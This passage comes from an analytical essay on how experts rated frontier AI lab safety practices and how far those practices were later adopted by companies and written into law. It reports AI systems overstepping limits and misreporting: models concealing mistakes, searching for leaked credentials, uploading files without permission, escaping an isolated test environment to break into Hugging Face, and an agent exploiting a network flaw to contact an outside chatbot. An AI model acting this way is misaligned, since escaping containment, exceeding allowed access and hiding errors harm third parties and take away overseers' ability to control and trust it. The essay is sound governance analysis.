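| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |

Support rises as the wording assumes more danger. In the last row, respondents only had to agree that a company should stop when its model can do something unacceptable, which is close to the "sufficiently dangerous" wording of 2023. The statement in the first row had the second-highest level of disagreement of all 98. Some of the differences may reflect who was still answering, since about 138 people rated the two statements on what should determine a pause and about 116 rated the two on what companies should do.

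Responses on outside verification followed a similar pattern. Respondents supported letting accredited third parties check whether a model has exceeded a threshold (1.28), but were much less sure about auditors who might not be accredited (0.46). The 2023 statement on third-party audits did not mention accreditation.

The paper's summary is more pessimistic than its data about expert agreement on what companies should do after crossing a capability threshold. It says experts agreed on disclosure but not on what other measures to take. Yet extra safeguards had a mean score of 1.23, well above public disclosure at 0.81. The greater difficulty is that respondents also agreed, with a mean of 1.13, that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate.

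The two surveys do share one result. In 2023, lab staff were less supportive than others of notifying governments before deployment. In the later survey, private-sector respondents were less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (a mean of 0.50, against 1.33 for everyone else). The later comparison seems to rest on only 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, since the published means are all multiples of 1/12 and 1/33 respectively.

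Schuett and colleagues describe their 2025 findings as suggestive rather than authoritative, partly because some of the old problems remained. They never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied it. Four participants thought the fixed answers didn't suit people who rejected the survey's assumptions. Even one of the most popular statements, that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), was ambiguous. It could mean that thresholds should withstand technological change or that they should be updated often, which are nearly opposite demands.

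In 2024 another team asked 76 experts about 27 measures against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. It asked separately whether each measure would be effective and whether it was technically feasible. At least 91% thought each measure was feasible. Views on effectiveness varied more: between 62% and 87% thought third-party audits before deployment would be effective, depending on the type of risk. Asking these two questions is more informative than asking whether labs "should" do something, although a technically feasible measure can still cost more than a company will pay.

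These results cannot be compared directly with those from 2023 because the topics and samples differ. The drop in the mean for pausing from 1.61 to 0.50 therefore does not show that experts changed their minds.

No one seems to have repeated the 2023 questionnaire. In the largest recent exercise, 272 experts assessed risks rather than company practices, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exercise used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers anonymously over several rounds. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), the panel went through three rounds in late 2025, judging the severity and probability of 24 categories of risk and considering who was responsible for dealing with them.

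*AI Security Priorities* (2026) comes closer to meeting the objection about trade-offs. Its organisers consulted more than 20 experts and had 14 workshop participants score possible priorities for protecting AI systems. They ranked these by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which accounted for the effort required and how much others were already doing. A group of 14 is too small to represent a field, but this kind of scoring makes it much harder to endorse everything at once.

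## Have the practices been adopted and made into standards?

Schuett and colleagues had a simple model of how company practices become law. Companies experiment with ways of governing themselves, best practices emerge, standard-setting bodies draw on those practices, and legislators write the standards into law. The authors meant the survey mainly to help best practices emerge, though they noted that the steps often happen in parallel. The steps have since overlapped, with legislators in California, New York and the European Union writing rules for advanced AI while companies were still revising their own policies.

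The survey can't show what companies would adopt, since its lab respondents spoke only for themselves. A lab that doesn't follow a practice most of them supported isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, because the executives who decide may never have agreed to it. It is more troubling when a company withdraws its own promise.

### The obstacles named in 2023

At the authors' workshop, one participant distinguished between obstacles to identifying best practices and obstacles to spreading them. Experts had no agreed criteria for evaluating models and no shared definition of AGI, and the field changed quickly while practices took time to refine. Even if experts agreed on practices, labs might not adopt them because of racing, antitrust law and fear of liability.

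Racing still looks like the most serious of these. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted several companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms, and none offered to stop first.

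In September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Company leaders disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

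Evaluation criteria are also still missing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. The company later proposed that all developers show their safeguards work before passing agreed capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the proposal did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check.

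### What the companies do now

Workshop participants also wanted a detailed analysis of what labs were already doing. Several organisations have since attempted one, though mostly by reading company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' written commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 2023 survey did not include specialists from these industries.

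The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also looks at conduct. Its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents and questionnaires that five of the companies returned. A panel of seven experts graded the evidence on a scale up to 4.3, giving Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The index does not include Microsoft, which the survey counted as an AGI lab.

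These grades do not measure how many of the 50 practices a company follows. The institute cannot verify what companies claim, and on some indicators it gives them credit for agreeing with a particular outlook, for example by endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Two of the seven panellists, Robert Trager and Stuart Russell, were also named respondents to the 2023 survey, so the index is not a fully independent view of which practices matter.

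The table shows whether companies have written seven practices from the survey into their policies, carried them out, or let outsiders check that they did. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so information about later developments comes from OpenAI and from news reports about it. These sources make OpenAI's record look fuller than its rivals', partly because OpenAI had serious incidents to explain.

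| Practice | Mean agreement | What the authors found in 2023 | Evidence from 2026 | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 1.8 | OpenAI had announced plans; no similar statements from Google DeepMind or Anthropic | Leading labs use outside testers; reviewers found no independent audit at Anthropic or Google DeepMind; OpenAI began a pilot with four outside assessors | Partly carried out |
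| Reporting safety incidents | 1.7 | No public statements about it | OpenAI disclosed six incidents and set itself deadlines | Carried out by OpenAI |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.6 | Open questions about what labs should do | Four companies weakened or voided written pledges; OpenAI paused twice | Carried out by OpenAI, on its own terms |
| Publishing internal risk assessments | 1.4 | Labs assessed risks; publication not discussed | OpenAI publishes evaluation results; Google DeepMind's model cards give less detail than its closest rivals' | Carried out, rarely checked |
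| Board risk committee / internal audit | 1.4 / 1.3 | Labs did not appear to have either | OpenAI has a board safety committee; Google DeepMind has no audit mechanism for its framework | Varies by company |
| Treating internal use like external deployment | 1.0 | Not discussed | OpenAI tests models before staff use them; Google DeepMind's framework now covers internal use | Written at both, carried out at OpenAI |
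| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.9 | Not discussed | The institute urged OpenAI to commit to telling authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold | Little evidence of a voluntary commitment |

### Who checks the companies?

A company can adopt a practice, such as third-party audits, without satisfying the people who wanted it. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits. But its reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. They also objected that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their testers, which could limit the testers' independence.

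The survey's statement was that labs should "commission" audits, which would normally mean paying for them. Nearly every respondent supported this statement, but a lab could satisfy it with an arrangement that the reviewers criticise. The survey had no questions about who should choose the auditors, what they should be allowed to see, or whether they could publish their findings.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot is one answer to a question from the 2023 workshop about how outsiders could examine a model without exposing sensitive information. Its main test will be whether the assessors can publish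 a finding that OpenAI dislikes.

OpenAI's incident reports leave more of the checking to the company. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, searched for leaked credentials and uploaded files to public websites without asking. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, nearly a year before the disclosure. OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer. Any employee can flag an incident, but the company decides which of these categories it falls into, and legal obligations can delay the details. Outsiders who don't know when a case was ready can't tell whether OpenAI met its deadline.

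The survey's version of this practice was instead that labs should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another. Public disclosure may reach both, but only after the company has decided what to include.

It is also hard to tell from the companies' organisation charts who holds authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop leadership from being able to override the group. That may go too far, since executives in most companies can overrule their advisers, but outsiders would at least need to know when leadership had done so. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body could stop a deployment without the executives' consent.

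### Weaker promises and real pauses

The 2025 version of METR's comparison of company policies lists conditions for halting development among their common elements. But by July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic, for example, had moved from a commitment to pause unilaterally towards one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as erosion of the voluntary system before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

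OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. It also cites an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

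The second pause followed a smaller failure. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

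The August pause comes close to what the survey recommended, since OpenAI acted partly on signs of a dangerous capability. It paused in September because containment failed. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume in both cases, so the pauses show that a leading lab can tolerate a temporary stop, but not that it would stop for as long as an outsider thought necessary.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system at OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An outsider could test that number, unlike the survey's phrase "sufficiently dangerous", but it doesn't address the harder question of when OpenAI should stop.

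### The risks before release

Four of the survey's five highest-rated statements mention deployment. Treating internal use like external deployment ranked 45th, and containing dangerous models ranked 33rd. Yet OpenAI has called the Hugging Face break-in its most severe incident of this kind, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company did not plan to release, so testing before release could not have prevented it. Respondents in 2023 had much less reason to worry about what a model might do during training, but their ranking would be a poor guide to priorities now.

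OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before partly restoring access. The episode supports the survey's call for a risk assessment before internal use, but it also shows that an assessment can miss problems.

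Under the November rules, a model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before staff use it outside an isolated environment. Once outside, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 lists outside testing only among the steps before public release. The Future of Life Institute had criticised the same gap in July, when OpenAI's external tests finished only after a period of broad internal use.

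### What has become law

Incident reporting has gone furthest towards becoming a binding requirement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

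These duties are narrower than the near-miss reporting proposed in the survey. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and some cases where a model deceives its developer. Several of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, such as agents uploading a workbook to a public site, would probably not have to be reported. This helps explain why Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, could tell Fried and Sabin months after SB 53 came into force that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

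The rules on outside evaluation vary more. California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and to disclose how much third parties were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The EU code expects independent evaluators to test models that pose systemic risk. It makes two exceptions, both open to dispute, for models that are as safe as one already assessed and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators.

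The EU code also contains a version of pausing. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties for general-purpose models are mandatory. Those duties have applied since August 2025, with the European Commission gaining its main enforcement powers a year later.

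SB 53 relies even more on companies' own rules. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but can change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. A company that secretly ignored its promise to pause would therefore break the law, but it could legally delete the promise if it did so openly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the same problem, noting that legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies to account, so accountability depends largely on what the frameworks commit them to.

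OpenAI now keeps two such documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements such as SB 53 and the EU code, while its Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping both is reasonable, since a company may want to do more than the law requires, but anyone checking a particular promise has to find out which document contains it.

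Some of the survey's less popular practices have been written into law more directly than its most popular ones. Registering large training runs with a government ranked 43rd of 50, but the AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a set amount of training compute, or of learning that it will. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, a practice that ranked 45th. California doesn't require third-party audits, which ranked third. Governments have their own reasons for wanting information, even if lab staff were less keen on providing it than other respondents were.

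Formal standards have played a smaller part than the four-step model suggests. Schuett and colleagues hoped that the risk management work of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would include risk assessments before training, tests for dangerous capabilities and pausing. But the final AI Act applies the relevant article to high-risk AI systems and deals with general-purpose models separately, which is why the code of practice became the more important text. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, lets an outside auditor certify a company's system for managing AI, but it doesn't set a level of danger at which the company must stop training a model.

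This overlap does not show that the survey influenced the rules. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, includes risk assessments, thresholds set in advance and readiness to pause, all close to statements in the survey. But both the UK document and the survey built on existing approaches. Crediting the survey with a particular rule would require a citation or a drafting record that connects them.
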